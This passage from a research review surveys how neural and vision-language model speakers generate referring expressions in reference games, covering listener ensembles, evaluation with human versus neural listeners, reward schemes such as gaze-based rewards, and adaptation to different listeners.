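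Wang and colleagues replaced the single listener with an ensemble of separately trained listeners and averaged their probabilities. Suppose that, given a nonsense string, three listeners each assign 98% probability to a different image. The average is then 33% for every image, and the speaker's loss rises from 0.02 to 1.10. Given "blue circle", all three assign 98% to the same image, so the average stays at 98%. The speaker can now achieve a low loss with nonsense only if most of the listeners misread it in the same way.

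The gap between training listeners and new listeners closed as the ensemble grew from one listener to 30. With 30 listeners, the share of the speaker's tokens from the ShapeWorld vocabulary rose from 1% to 48%.

Wang and colleagues also tried dropout, a substitute that needs less computing. It runs one network many times, with a random 10% of its internal signals switched off each time. The averaged listener remained overconfident, and neither more runs nor a higher dropout rate solved the problem. This is probably because all the runs share the same learned weights and so make mostly the same mistakes. Networks that start from different random weights and learn from different data are less likely to agree about strings that none of them was trained on.

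No people took part in these experiments. The new listeners had the same design as the training listeners and learned from the same kind of captions, so they could share errors that people would not make. About half the tokens from the speaker trained with 30 listeners were still unrelated to shapes or colours. The speaker with 15 tokens lost 10 points with new listeners even though it could not use unfamiliar words, so overconfidence about such words cannot be the only cause of the gap.

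### Captions that help networks but not people

A caption can be more useful to a network than to people even when its speaker has never trained with a listener. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) tested ClipCap, an ordinary captioner that sees only the target image, on sets of ten nearly identical video frames from ImageCoDe. The listener, CLIP, is the image-matching network that PICL also uses. It found the right frame 27.9% of the time from ClipCap's captions and 17.4% of the time from captions by people who had seen all ten frames, compared with 10% by chance.

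The test with people used all 522 sets where CLIP had succeeded with the neural caption and another 522 where it had failed.

| Listener | Captions by people | Captions by ClipCap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

CLIP scored 50% because half the sets were chosen on the basis that their captions had worked for it. That choice didn't fix people's score, which was still only 12.8%, barely above chance. The captions look like plain English but are often wrong, such as "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it."

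Dessì and colleagues could not explain how CLIP extracted the information. The two networks may share a code, because ClipCap uses a CLIP image encoder. A slight difference between frames could alter the encoding, which could change ClipCap's choice of words in a way that CLIP's text encoder detects. They tested only one captioner with one listener, so it is unclear how common the effect is. But the result is a good reason to distrust an evaluating listener that shares components with the speaker.

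Training with such a listener can also make captions more useful to people. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train ClipCap with a frozen CLIP as the listener. Workers then tried to pick the target from ten similar images in Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures with their accompanying text. They succeeded 36.2% of the time with ClipCap's captions from before this training, 47.6% with those from after it, and 42.8% with the human-written text.

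The gain was possible partly because the original captions were so uninformative. For one picture, the web page and the untrained captioner both had "digital art selected for the #", while the trained captioner produced "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Training reduced the captions' overlap with the human-written text, as measured by CIDEr, by 37%, but it also made them mention more colours and other visible details, which people can use. Captions that depart from human wording are therefore not necessarily worse, particularly when people wrote the original words for some other purpose. The team suggests alternating between several listeners during training, so that the speaker is less likely to learn the quirks of one.

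### Rewarding natural language

Vered, Oren and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Image Captioning*, trained the speaker and listener together but tried to stop them from developing a private language. They rewarded the speaker for a weighted combination of helping the listener and scoring high on CIDEr against human captions of the same photograph. For a quarter of the training captions, the speaker passed the listener its probabilities for every word instead of a single chosen word, as Luo and Shakhnarovich's speaker had done.

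Vered and colleagues compared this system with an earlier captioner trained with a frozen listener, at settings where both had about the same CIDEr score. The neural listener ranked 5,000 photographs by how well they matched a caption. It placed the target in its top ten 55.8% of the time with the earlier captioner and 86.3% with this system. When Mechanical Turk workers chose between two similar photographs, their accuracy rose from 72% to 75%. With 300 photographs per system, a 3-point difference could easily be chance.

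The sizes of the two gains are not directly comparable because ranking 5,000 photographs and choosing between two are different tasks. But a gain with the simulated listener did not even guarantee a gain with people. A version of the system that always passed a single chosen word reached 81.8% with its simulated listener, well above the earlier captioner, but people succeeded 69% of the time, slightly less often than with the captioner.

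In another experiment, they separated the listener's learning from the speaker's by freezing the earlier captioner and continuing to train only the listener on its captions. The share of targets in the listener's top ten rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, although the captions could not have become any clearer to people. A joint listener's score thus partly measures how well it has learned the speaker's habits.

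The CIDEr reward kept the captions readable. When Vered and colleagues chose settings at which the systems did equally well with their neural listeners, raters preferred the new system's English. A reward for natural wording can prevent structural drift, but it doesn't ensure that people will get the same information from a caption as the network does.

### What a fair test requires

The evaluating listener should be separate from any listener that helped to choose or train the speaker's words. It should also have learned from separate data and, if possible, have a different architecture and image encoder. Separate data alone is not enough, as *ShapeGlot* found when its point-cloud speaker gained far more with a neural listener than with people. A different architecture helps but is not enough either, since ALBEF overrated the emitter-suppressor captions that Fried and colleagues tested.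 A neural evaluating listener is most useful for catching failures cheaply. If a new network trained on ordinary English cannot understand a speaker, as happened with the 51,000-token vocabulary, the speaker's language has probably drifted. However, people may still fail to understand a speaker that the network understands.

Comparisons also need a control for fluency. Researchers can compare systems at equal fluency, as Vered and colleagues did with CIDEr, or report people's ratings beside the success rates. CIDEr is a poor control when the human captions are vague, as they were in Conceptual Captions. No fluency measure will detect pragmatic drift.

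The final claim needs a test with people, on games not used to tune the system, because the winner's curse applies to human scores too. Suppose a team tries ten equally good settings on 100 games each, and the true success rate is 80%. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so the best of the ten scores will be about 86% on average. Testing the chosen setting on new games removes this bias, but a small test is still imprecise. When Hu and Tang rescored their language models' instructions on 64 new items, the average bias disappeared, but single estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. For success rates near 80%, each speaker needs about 500 independent judgements for a 5-point difference to be twice its standard error.

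## Do current vision-language models refer informatively, and does training with a listener help?

Vision-language models are large neural networks that take images and text and produce text. Without special training, they often describe an object at length without making clear which one they mean. In one test, people found the target 60% of the time from GPT-4o's descriptions and about 90% of the time from other people's descriptions. Training a model on whether a listener finds the target does help. In two studies, it raised people's success by as much as 10 or 11 percentage points, although in one of them the most successful speakers also used the most words.

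These models take the whole image as input, so each is a literal speaker that sees the distractors. The models below came out between 2023 and 2025. The best models of late 2026 are generally more capable, so their error rates may well be lower than GPT-4o's.

### Too many words and too little information

*Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces RefOI, a benchmark that measures whether people can find an object from a description and how many of the words help them. It has 1,485 photographs of about 50 kinds of object. In a third of the photographs, the target is the only object of its kind, and the rest contain others of the same kind. People supplied three written and two spoken descriptions of each target. The team avoided photographs from COCO because many models were trained on them.

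Most of the models received the photograph with a red box around the target. The default prompt was to give a description that uniquely identified the object, and the brief prompt added an instruction to be as concise as possible. People then saw the photograph without the box and could click on an object, report that several objects matched, or report that they could not find the target.

| Speaker | Prompt | People found the target | Several objects matched | Words that did not help |
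|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, spoken | – | 92.2% | 0.7% | 9% |
| People, written | – | 89.3% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | Default | 59.8% | 24.0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Brief | 51.7% | 31.5% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Brief, step by step | 65.6% | 17.4% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | Brief, with Grice's maxims | 63.5% | 19.8% | 62% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | Default | 52.2% | 24.9% | 93% |
| LLaVA-34B | Default | 46.5% | 31.5% | 93% |
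| LLaVA-34B | Brief | 36.8% | 51.5% | 56% |
| CogVLM-Grounding | Brief | 33.5% | 52.5% | 30% |

The last column covers only descriptions that identified the object. In those, nine in ten of GPT-4o's words under the default prompt did not help people find it. Yet a quarter of its descriptions fitted more than one object. A description can be both wordy and ambiguous, because a speaker can list many details that every object of the kind shares. "A round brown cookie with chocolate chips" is longer than "the largest cookie" and may fit everything on the tray. Wright and Suhr also consider current models needlessly wordy. They cite *When more words say less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026), which treats length and specificity as separate properties of an image description.

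The models usually recognized the target object. People given GPT-4o's default descriptions found the target 83% of the time when it was the only object of its kind, but 48% of the time when there were others of the same kind. With people's spoken descriptions, the figures were 94% and 92%.

Asking GPT-4o to be brief removed useful words along with useless ones. Its success rate fell by 8 points, and people more often reported that several objects matched the description. Adding "Think step by step" to the brief prompt raised success by 14 points, and adding a definition of Grice's maxims raised it by 12, but both made the descriptions more redundant. Neither prompt requires the model to test its description on a listener. Even when the model reasoned step by step, people found the target only 55% of the time if other objects of the same kind were present.

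Ma and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on location when referring to objects, while the models preferred combinations of visual features. To test this in a controlled setting, the team made 625 simple images of two shapes in which the target was always the smaller, lighter, left and square one. They varied how much the other shape differed in each respect. People chose a feature more often when the difference was larger. The team measured the LLaVA models' preferences from the probabilities they gave each word, and found that these depended much less on the size of the difference. A speaker with a good internal listener should behave more like people, since "smaller" is more likely to identify the target when the sizes differ a lot.

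Automatic scores would have misrepresented these models. CogVLM-Grounding had the highest CIDEr scores of any model, at about 41, but people found its targets only a third of the time. GPT-4o's default descriptions scored 0.03 on CIDEr, yet people found their targets almost twice as often. The team also used CogVLM-Grounding as an evaluating listener, and its results agreed with people's only 69% of the time on average. One reason is that such a listener tends to pick the most prominent object. If the target is the most prominent cookie, the word "cookie" counts as a success, although a person wouldn't know which cookie was meant.

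### Do a model's probabilities follow the theory?

A language model assigns a probability to every sentence it could produce, so researchers can compare its preferences directly with those of an RSA speaker. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The games had no pictures. Each listed seven pieces of furniture in words, giving the size, colour, type and orientation of each. The RSA speaker was

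S1(u | t) ∝ ( L0(t | u) / |u| )^α

where |u| is the length of the utterance. Under this rule, a description that is twice as long must make the literal listener twice as likely to find the target, or it scores lower.

Over 2,940 games, Llama's ranking of the candidate descriptions had a correlation of 0.74 with the ranking from an RSA model that used written rules to decide whether a description was true of an object. The linear correlation between their scores was only 0.30. When the RSA model used a prompted language model for that decision instead, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.29.

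The rank correlation overstates how closely Llama agrees with RSA. Many of the candidate descriptions fit one of the other six objects and were false of the target. RSA ranks those lowest, so a model can get a fairly high correlation just by avoiding false descriptions. Among the descriptions to which Llama gave the highest probability, the correlations were much lower, from about −0.25 to 0.50. Llama also tended to favour full literal descriptions over shorter ones that left out unnecessary features, the same fault that Ma and colleagues found in larger models.

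This is weak evidence about communication, because nobody tried to find the furniture from Llama's descriptions. People might do better with some of the longer descriptions that this version of RSA penalises, since a redundant word can help an unreliable listener. The experiment does show that a model can learn from a lot of human text without acquiring the preferences of an RSA speaker.

### Can a model check its own descriptions?

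A model that can recognise a bad description could serve as its own internal listener. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared producing and judging in 14 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three tasks, none of them a reference game. In the first, models had to reject the false assumption in a question such as "How old is the current king of France?" In the second they chose between words like "the" and "a", and in the third they completed a logical conclusion. Each task also had a version in which the model judged a finished answer.

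Many of the smaller models were much better at judging than at speaking. On the word-choice task, Qwen-3-14B's accuracy was 56 points higher as a judge than as a speaker. By contrast, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word on that task, but their accuracy as judges was 14 and 18 points lower.

A self-check is useful only where the model produces a bad answer and then judges correctly. It could have helped GPT-4o somewhat on one set of questions with false claims, where the model had given a bad answer to 39% of the items it judged correctly. But it had also given a bad answer to 95% of the items it misjudged, and a self-check would probably miss most of those. On word choice, GPT-4o scored lower in production on the items it judged correctly (64%) than on those it misjudged (100%). How well a model judges therefore has to be measured for each task.

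In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested models as listeners in reference games with colour patches and colour grids. The models had difficulty with colour descriptions whose meaning depends on context, such as "blue" when Monroe and colleagues' players used it for the more typical of two blues. A speaker that used such a model as its listener would inherit these errors.

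### Rewarding descriptions that work

Researchers can try a model's descriptions on a listener and train the model on the results, instead of asking the model to judge them. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (Tang, Mao and Suhr, 2024) does this with a game set in realistic 3D rooms. The speaker and listener stand in different places and see three balls. The target looks blue to the speaker, but all three look red to the listener, so the speaker has to describe where it is. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

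Before any training, people found the right ball 64.9% of the time with GPT-4o as the speaker and 55.7% with LLaVA-1.5, compared with 87.6% with a human speaker. Human speakers more often described the ball's position relative to themselves or the listener, while the models mostly related it to other objects in the room.

The team then collected descriptions from LLaVA-1.5, recorded which ball a human or automated listener chose, and used reinforcement learning to make successful descriptions more likely. After one round with fewer than 200 descriptions, people's success at picking the right ball rose from 58.9% to as much as 69.3%, which was better than with GPT-4o. With so few examples, the model more likely learned to make better use of what it could already describe than learned much about space.

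The results from Groma, another neural listener in the study, show why the test with people was necessary. In rooms where the balls were placed at random, human listeners succeeded 90% of the time with human speakers, 68% with GPT-4o and 55% with LLaVA-1.5. Groma succeeded 64%, 67% and 62% of the time, so by its results GPT-4o would be a slightly better speaker than a person.

Gul and Artzi (2024) used a related method, which Wright and Suhr describe as a contextual bandit. Each game is a single choice with a single reward, positive if the listener finds the target and negative if not. The drawback is that every word in a description gets the same credit. If "a white bowl with red sauce on a wooden table" succeeds because only one bowl is white, training also encourages mentioning the sauce and the table.

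### Rewarding each word by where a listener looks

Wright and Suhr tried to credit the words in a description that help a person find the target. People's eyes move around a picture as they hear it described, and these movements show which words bring them closer to the target. Wright and Suhr trained a listener to predict the movements, starting from Molmo-7B-D, an open vision-language model that can point to a location in an image. They trained it on 16,982 recordings of people's eye movements as they listened to descriptions from RefCOCO. For each word, the listener predicts where a person would look after hearing it. On recordings kept out of training, its last predicted gaze landed on the target 84.4% of the time.

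The speaker was another copy of Molmo-7B-D. In each training game, it described an object in a photograph, the gaze listener predicted a path, and one of four rules turned the path into rewards. The table shows each rule's rewards for an invented game in which the listener's gaze starts 100 pixels from the target, reaches it at the word "pink" and then moves away.

| | "man" | "in" | "pink" | "shirt" |
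|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target after the word | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Final-hit reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-hit reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First-hit reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance reward | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The final-hit rule rewards every word if the gaze ends on the target, and the any-hit rule does so if the gaze touches the target at any point. The first-hit rule rewards only the words up to the first hit, plus the decision to stop. The distance rule gives the word at step i

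reward = ( dᵢ₋₁ − dᵢ ) / d₀

where d is the distance from the gaze to the target and d₀ is the distance at the start. These rewards add up to at most 1 however long the description is, so a speaker gains nothing by continuing once the gaze has arrived. With the any-hit rule, each extra word is another chance to touch the target, and the rule itself does not penalise length.

For comparison, Wright and Suhr trained speakers with an ordinary Molmo listener that had not been trained on gaze data. The listener pointed once, after the whole description, when they used the outcome reward, and pointed after each word when they used the other rules. This can separate the effect of the rule from that of the gaze data.

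### Success, length and time

The human test used 200 targets from each of four test sets, two from RefCOCO and two from RefOI. Three people heard each description and clicked on the object they thought it meant. The last column gives the average time from the start of the speech to a correct identification.

| Speaker | Success with people | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |
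| Molmo, no extra training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary listener, outcome | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary listener, any hit | 85.0% | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Ordinary listener, distance | 73.9% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary listener, first hit | 66.8% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gaze listener, any hit | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze listener, final hit | 77.7% | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaze listener, distance | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
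| Gaze listener, first hit | 73.3% | 4.2 | 4.9 |

No single speaker achieved both of the gains reported in the study's abstract, a rise in success from 75.2% to 80.0% and a fall in length from 15.4 words to 4.0. The speaker that reached 80.0% used 9.5 words, and the one that used 4.0 words reached 75.5%. If each of the 800 descriptions counts as one observation, the standard error of a difference between two speakers is about 2 percentage points, so the gain to 80.0% is probably real. The 4.0-word speaker was roughly as successful as the original model, but it used a quarter of the words and saved people about 3 seconds.

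The outcome reward raised success the most, by almost 11 points, and made the descriptions longer. With the any-hit reward and an ordinary listener, they grew to 24.4 words, and people clicked before the end of the speech in 45% of trials, compared with 5% for descriptions by people. The last sentence of one long description refers to a bowl "highlighted by a red box", but only the speaker could see the box.

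Which speaker is best depends on how long a mistake takes to correct. Suppose that every attempt takes the average time in the table and that each wrong choice adds a fixed correction time. The outcome speaker takes 3.7 seconds longer than the gaze speaker with the distance reward, but its failure rate is 10.5 percentage points lower, so it is the better choice if a correction takes more than about 35 seconds. The speaker that reached 80.0% is never the best of the three, because the outcome speaker beats it when corrections take more than about 29 seconds and the distance speaker beats it when they take less than about 42. Human speakers beat all three whatever the correction time, since their descriptions were both quicker and more successful.

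### More words only when they are needed

People differ from all the trained speakers in a way the averages don't show. One RefOI test set shows a single prominent target with few or no distractors, and the other shows several similar objects.

| Speaker | Words, single object | Success | Words, similar objects | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.4 | 93.5% | 5.0 | 84.8% |
| Molmo, no extra training | 15.6 | 88.3% | 17.0 | 62.8% |
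| Ordinary listener, outcome | 18.7 | 92.0% | 18.4 | 74.7% |
| Gaze listener, any hit | 9.9 | 89.0% | 9.2 | 65.8% |
| Gaze listener, distance | 3.9 | 90.3% | 3.6 | 64.3% |

People used 3.6 times as many words when there were similar objects as when there were not, while the three trained speakers used slightly fewer. Training changed how much the speakers said in general, but they did not learn to say more when more detail was needed. Monroe and colleagues' much smaller literal speaker did learn this after training on people's colour games.

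The two gaze speakers in the table also gained little with similar objects. People's success was only 1.5 and 3 points higher with these speakers than with the original Molmo, and differences that small could be chance with 200 targets. With the outcome speaker, it was 12 points higher. The any-hit gaze speaker had its largest gain, also about 12 points, on the RefCOCO set of objects other than people. The gaze listener was trained on RefCOCO descriptions, so it may have worked best on this kind of display.

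### How much does the gaze contribute?

Most of the reduction in length seems to come from the reward rule. With the distance reward, the speaker trained with an ordinary listener produced descriptions of 4.4 words, compared with 4.0 for the one trained with the gaze listener, and people's success differed by less than 2 points. Training with a version of the gaze listener that predicted only the final point led to descriptions of 21.5 words. The gaze data did change the kind of description. The gaze speaker with the distance reward was the only trained speaker that mostly used location, as people do. For a bowl of sauce that a person called "bowl on bottom left", it produced "Bottom-left".

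Wright and Suhr made several further comparisons with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the evaluating listener instead of people.

| Speaker | Success with Qwen2.5-VL | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo, no extra training | 45.7% | 16.4 |
| Outcome reward | 61.9% | 19.7 |
| Outcome reward with a length penalty | 61.1% | 9.5 |
| Gaze listener, any hit | 51.8% | 8.9 |
| Gaze listener, first hit | 54.2% | 5.2 |
| Trained on about 88 human descriptions | 60.3% | 3.3 |
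| Trained on about 8,800 human descriptions | 64.4% | 3.3 |

A small penalty for each word halved the length of the outcome speaker's descriptions and lowered its success rate by less than a point. At a similar length, the outcome speaker's success rate was 9 points higher than the any-hit gaze speaker's. Training on human descriptions worked better still. About 88 examples from RefCOCO were enough to train a speaker whose short descriptions succeeded more often than those of any gaze-trained speaker. Further training with the gaze listener made the speaker trained on human descriptions worse.

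These results make it doubtful that a model needs a simulated gaze to become concise. They would be more convincing with human listeners, because the scores with Qwen2.5-VL were misleading for some speakers. With Qwen2.5-VL as the listener, the first-hit gaze speaker scored 8.5 points higher than the original Molmo, but with human listeners it scored 2 points lower. Wright and Suhr attribute this to a reward that stops at the first hit, whether or not the gaze stays on the target. In training, the predicted gaze remained on the target only 37% of the time after reaching it. Two of the four human test sets came from RefCOCO, which favours a speaker that has learned RefCOCO's style.

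The gaze method did not transfer well to other models either. With Qwen2.5-VL as the evaluating listener, the outcome reward raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 28% to 53% and PaliGemma-3B from 32% to 43%, while the gaze listener with the distance reward lowered them to 21% and 29%. Wright and Suhr think this is partly because they kept the training settings they had chosen for Molmo.

### A language model proposes and a procedure selects

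A speaker can also keep the explicit reasoning of the older pragmatic speakers and use a language model for the parts of RSA that were hard to write by hand, the possible utterances and the judgements of which objects they fit. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation*, obtain both from GPT-3.5. Their system, called SAGE, works in rounds:

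1. GPT-3.5 proposes four or eight descriptions of the target without considering the distractors.
2. GPT-3.5 judges whether each description is true of each object.
3. A fixed rule works out each description's contrastivity, which is the share of distractors that it rules out.
4. If a description rules out all of them, the system sends it. Otherwise GPT-3.5 adds a detail to the best ones, and the system returns to the second step, for up to five rounds.

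Like Andreas and Klein's speaker, this method combines a literal listener with a source of descriptions that ignores context. The extra rounds help when none of the first descriptions is distinctive.

The test used written descriptions of coloured shapes in a room, with one, four or eight distractors that each differed from the target in at most two features. A researcher checked by hand how many distractors each description ruled out in 100 games per setting. SAGE did better than GPT-3.5 reasoning step by step in a single call when there were four or eight distractors, but there was no significant difference with one. A version of SAGE that stopped after the first round did worse than both, so the benefit came from repeated checking and revision.

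Contrastivity is a more generous measure than referential success. If a description is true of the target and has contrastivity C with N distractors, a literal listener picks the target with probability

1 / ( 1 + N · (1 − C) )

With eight distractors and a contrastivity of 0.75, two distractors still fit the description, so the listener succeeds only a third of the time. The selection rule also ignores length. If several descriptions rule out every distractor, the system picks one at random, and some descriptions from the later rounds were long or repeated the same feature. Adding RSA's cost term to the rule would be a simple fix.

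The weakest component was GPT-3.5's judgement of whether a description was true of an object. With four distractors, the system often had a description that the researcher considered fully distinctive after the first round, but kept revising it because GPT-3.5 had wrongly judged it true of a distractor. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it might also describe the target well enough in one call to make the selection procedure unnecessary. To settle whether the procedure is still necessary, one would compare a current model with and without it, on displays with many similar objects and with people as the listeners.

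## What happens when the real listener differs from the simulated one?

A pragmatic speaker's descriptions can fail when the real listener knows different words, sees differently or draws fewer inferences than the simulated one. In one simulated game with photographs, a speaker that simulated a generic listener did no better than one that simulated no listener when the real listener did not know the topic. Adapting to a particular listener usually helps, but only two of the studies below tested an adapting speaker with human listeners.

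### A technical term for an expert and a novice

Suppose a display shows four sailing boats: a ketch, a schooner and two sloops. The target is the ketch. The ketch and the schooner both have two masts, but only the ketch has the taller one in front. An expert listener knows the word "ketch", while a novice who hears it has to guess among the four boats. The success rates in the table are invented. The table scores each description as S1 does in RSA, by the logarithm of the listener's success rate minus a penalty of 0.1 per word. The best score for each listener is in bold.

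| Description | Success, expert | Success, novice | Score, expert | Score, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ketch" | 100% | 25% | **−0.10** | −1.49 |
| "boat with two masts" | 50% | 50% | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| "boat with two masts, the taller in front" | 95% | 95% | −0.85 | **−0.85** |

"Ketch" is the best choice for the expert and the worst for the novice. The speaker fails with the novice because it simulates an expert. Unlike the overconfident listeners described earlier, this simulated listener correctly predicts how experts respond.

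When it is unclear whether the listener is an expert, the long description is usually safer. Ignoring message length, "ketch" succeeds more often only if the probability that the listener is an expert is above 93%.

### Listeners who infer less than the speaker expects

Listeners can also know the same words but differ in how much they infer from them. Naszádi and colleagues simulated this with images of coloured shapes, which a speaker describes by colour, shape or both. An explicit speaker expects a literal listener, while a concise speaker leaves out more words because it expects the listener to reason about the speaker. In the earlier example with squares and circles, a concise speaker might say only "blue" for the blue square.

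Both speakers played the game with a neural listener that had learned the words from examples. At test time, the listener either took the words literally or reasoned about the speaker. With five images to choose from, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Listener | Success with explicit speaker | Success with concise speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Reasoning | 85.6% | 81.2% |

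Reasoning helped the listener a little with the concise speaker, but both listeners did better with the explicit speaker. The listener had not learned the words perfectly, so extra words helped it. Naszádi and colleagues picked the settings that made the difference between speakers largest, so a difference of 4 or 5 points is near the upper end of what they found.

Overestimating how much a listener will infer does more harm than underestimating it. Overestimating lowers success by 5 points with a literal listener, while underestimating a reasoning listener doesn't reduce accuracy and adds about one word every seven messages. Since people vary in how deeply they reason, an explicit speaker seems the better default for strangers.

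Explicit language was also better to learn from. Literal listeners that learned the words from the explicit speaker later succeeded 80.7% of the time, compared with 79.1% for those that learned from the concise one. For listeners that reasoned while learning, the success rates were 84.8% and 83.2%. A concise speaker names fewer features, so each message teaches less. Using "blue" for the square can also mislead a literal learner into treating the blue circle beside it as evidence of what "blue" does not mean. The whole language had only 11 words and no people took part, so the results are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

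### A speaker that rewrites for its audience

*Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) tests what a speaker gains by simulating the listener it actually has. The photographs and descriptions come from PhotoBook, a collection of chats in which pairs of people worked out which pictures they had in common. The researchers sorted them into five topics (appliances, food, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and vehicles) and trained one neural listener on each. Given a person's description and six similar photographs, these listeners found the target 83% of the time on their own topic and 19% on the others, barely above the 17% expected from guessing.

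The speaker learned from all five topics. It drafts a description, and a simulator predicts which photograph the listener will choose. If the simulator predicts the wrong photograph, the system adjusts the speaker's internal representation of the display to make the right choice more likely, and the speaker drafts again. This continues until the simulator predicts the right choice or the attempts run out. The speaker's own weights stay fixed, so it can adapt to a different audience by using a different simulator.

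The team compared a generic simulator, which learned to predict a listener trained on every topic, with simulators that each learned to predict one specialist.

| Speaker | Success on the listener's topic | Success on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 52.3% | 19.1% |
| Generic simulator | 65.1% | 19.1% |
| Simulator of this listener | 71.8% | 26.7% |

The generic simulator raised success by 13 points when the listener knew the topic but did not raise it when the listener was unfamiliar with the topic. Most of the pragmatic speakers in the earlier sections also use a generic internal listener, so their gains may not extend to people who lack the vocabulary that the internal listener learned.

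Simulating the right listener helped on unfamiliar topics, but success there was still low. Successful descriptions used fewer words from the photograph's topic and more words that people learn early in life. For a listener trained only on food, the speaker described a pink food truck as "pink donuts". For one trained only on indoor scenes, it described a salad with "must bookshelves in the salad?"

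Nobody tested these descriptions on people, and the team warns that people might not understand the less natural ones. The simulator had learned to predict the same listener that scored each description, so some of the gain may come from that network's quirks. The evidence that the generic simulator fails is therefore stronger than the evidence that the specific one helps.

### Finding out what a listener understands

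The PhotoBook speaker was given its listener's type in advance, but the speaker in *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games* (Corona, Alaniz and Akata, 2019) has to infer it. Given two images, it names one attribute of the target, such as a bird's "brown back". The simulated listeners came in 25 groups of 100, and listeners in the same group tended to understand the same attributes. When a listener did not understand an attribute, it mostly guessed.

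The speaker plays a series of practice games with each new listener. A memory network records which attributes it used and whether they worked, and a second network uses this record to estimate how well each attribute will work next time. On three image collections, speakers with the memory did better than speakers without it. They also did better than a simple rule of keeping one attribute until it failed and then trying another. This suggests that the speaker had learned which attributes are related, so it could use a failure with one to predict how well others would work.

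One set of listeners understood all colour attributes poorly, as a rough model of colour blindness. In the first game, the speaker described birds to them by colour. By the tenth game, it had begun to describe patterns such as a spotted belly, and after 100 games it hardly mentioned colour, even when colour was the clearest difference between the birds.

Performance fell sharply when the speaker and the listeners used different vision networks, although the speaker still did better than one choosing attributes at random. Corona and colleagues note that people and machines also differ in how they see. A speaker may misjudge a person who knows every word it uses, because the two do not see the same differences between the images. The study did not test this with human listeners.

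### Updating the speaker between rounds

*Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with people in repeated reference games, where the same four photographs each appear as the target six times. After every round, the system trains its captioner a little further on that round, so the model itself adapts to its partner.

In the main experiment, 57 participants described sets of very similar photographs to the model, which acted as the listener. The model's success rate rose from 37% in the first round to 93% in the last. A version that received the same messages but did not update stayed only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. The improvement therefore came from the model's learning, not from people finding words it already understood.

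In another experiment, the model was the speaker and 53 people were the listeners. When a listener chose correctly, the model trained on the description it had given and on the noun phrases in that description. Success with "a living room filled with lots of furniture" therefore made the model more likely to say "living room", and by the third round it said only that. The model did not update after a wrong choice. Descriptions became much shorter over the six rounds, and accuracy stayed high.

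The photographs in this second experiment showed different kinds of things, such as an elephant and a boat, so a short label would probably have worked from the start. The experiment shows that a speaker can use a person's choices to drop unneeded words, but it is weaker evidence that the speaker learned anything specific to that person.

Simulations showed why the noun phrases mattered. When Hawkins and colleagues replaced them with a penalty on length, the speaker cut off the ends of its sentences, shortening "a couple of zebra standing next to trees" to "a couple". When they removed the part of the training that compares the target with the distractors, the speaker often ended up using the same one-word label for several similar photographs.

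Adapting to one partner can also make a model worse with the next. Hawkins and colleagues penalized changes to the model's original predictions for other photographs. In the listener role, adaptation lowered accuracy on new sets of photographs by 10% without the penalty and 2% with it.

### Descriptions that only one listener understands

Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022), in *Know your audience*, trained speakers to be understood by one listener and misunderstood by another. The idea comes from Dixit, a party game in which a player scores only if some, but not all, of the others guess the right picture. In each game, two neural listeners receive the same description and choose among four images. The speaker's reward is

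reward = (1 if listener A is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if listener B is right, otherwise 0)

The two listeners were copies of one network that did not change during training. Listener A saw the original images, while listener B saw them cropped, blurred or in grey. The main images were simple pictures of coloured clothes.

The speaker first described one picture as "the yellow jacket with a black hood". After training against a listener with blurred vision that could still see colour, it produced "a hooded jacket". After training against a listener that saw only grey, it produced "yellow". The last two descriptions are both true of the jacket, and they differ because the speaker left out what listener B could have used in each case.

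With cropped images, the speaker learned to describe the item outside the crop. Listener A's success stayed about the same, while listener B's fell to chance. With grey images, training widened the gap between the listeners from 9 percentage points to 42. Prompting the untrained speaker to name colours produced a gap of at most 17 points. When trained with listener A alone, the speaker did not specialise in this way. For example, when a picture contained two items, it mentioned both more often.

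How informative a description is therefore depends on both the alternatives and the listener. Given the same picture and distractors, "yellow" can identify the target for one listener but give another no information.

The gap between listeners can grow even when the favoured one understands less. On COCO photographs, the speaker switched to phrases such as "a red and white", and the gap grew from almost nothing to 16 points, but both listeners were far less successful than before training. All the listeners were neural networks that differed only in what they could see, so it is unknown whether the method would work for two groups of people with different knowledge.

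### Do large models shorten their descriptions with a familiar partner?

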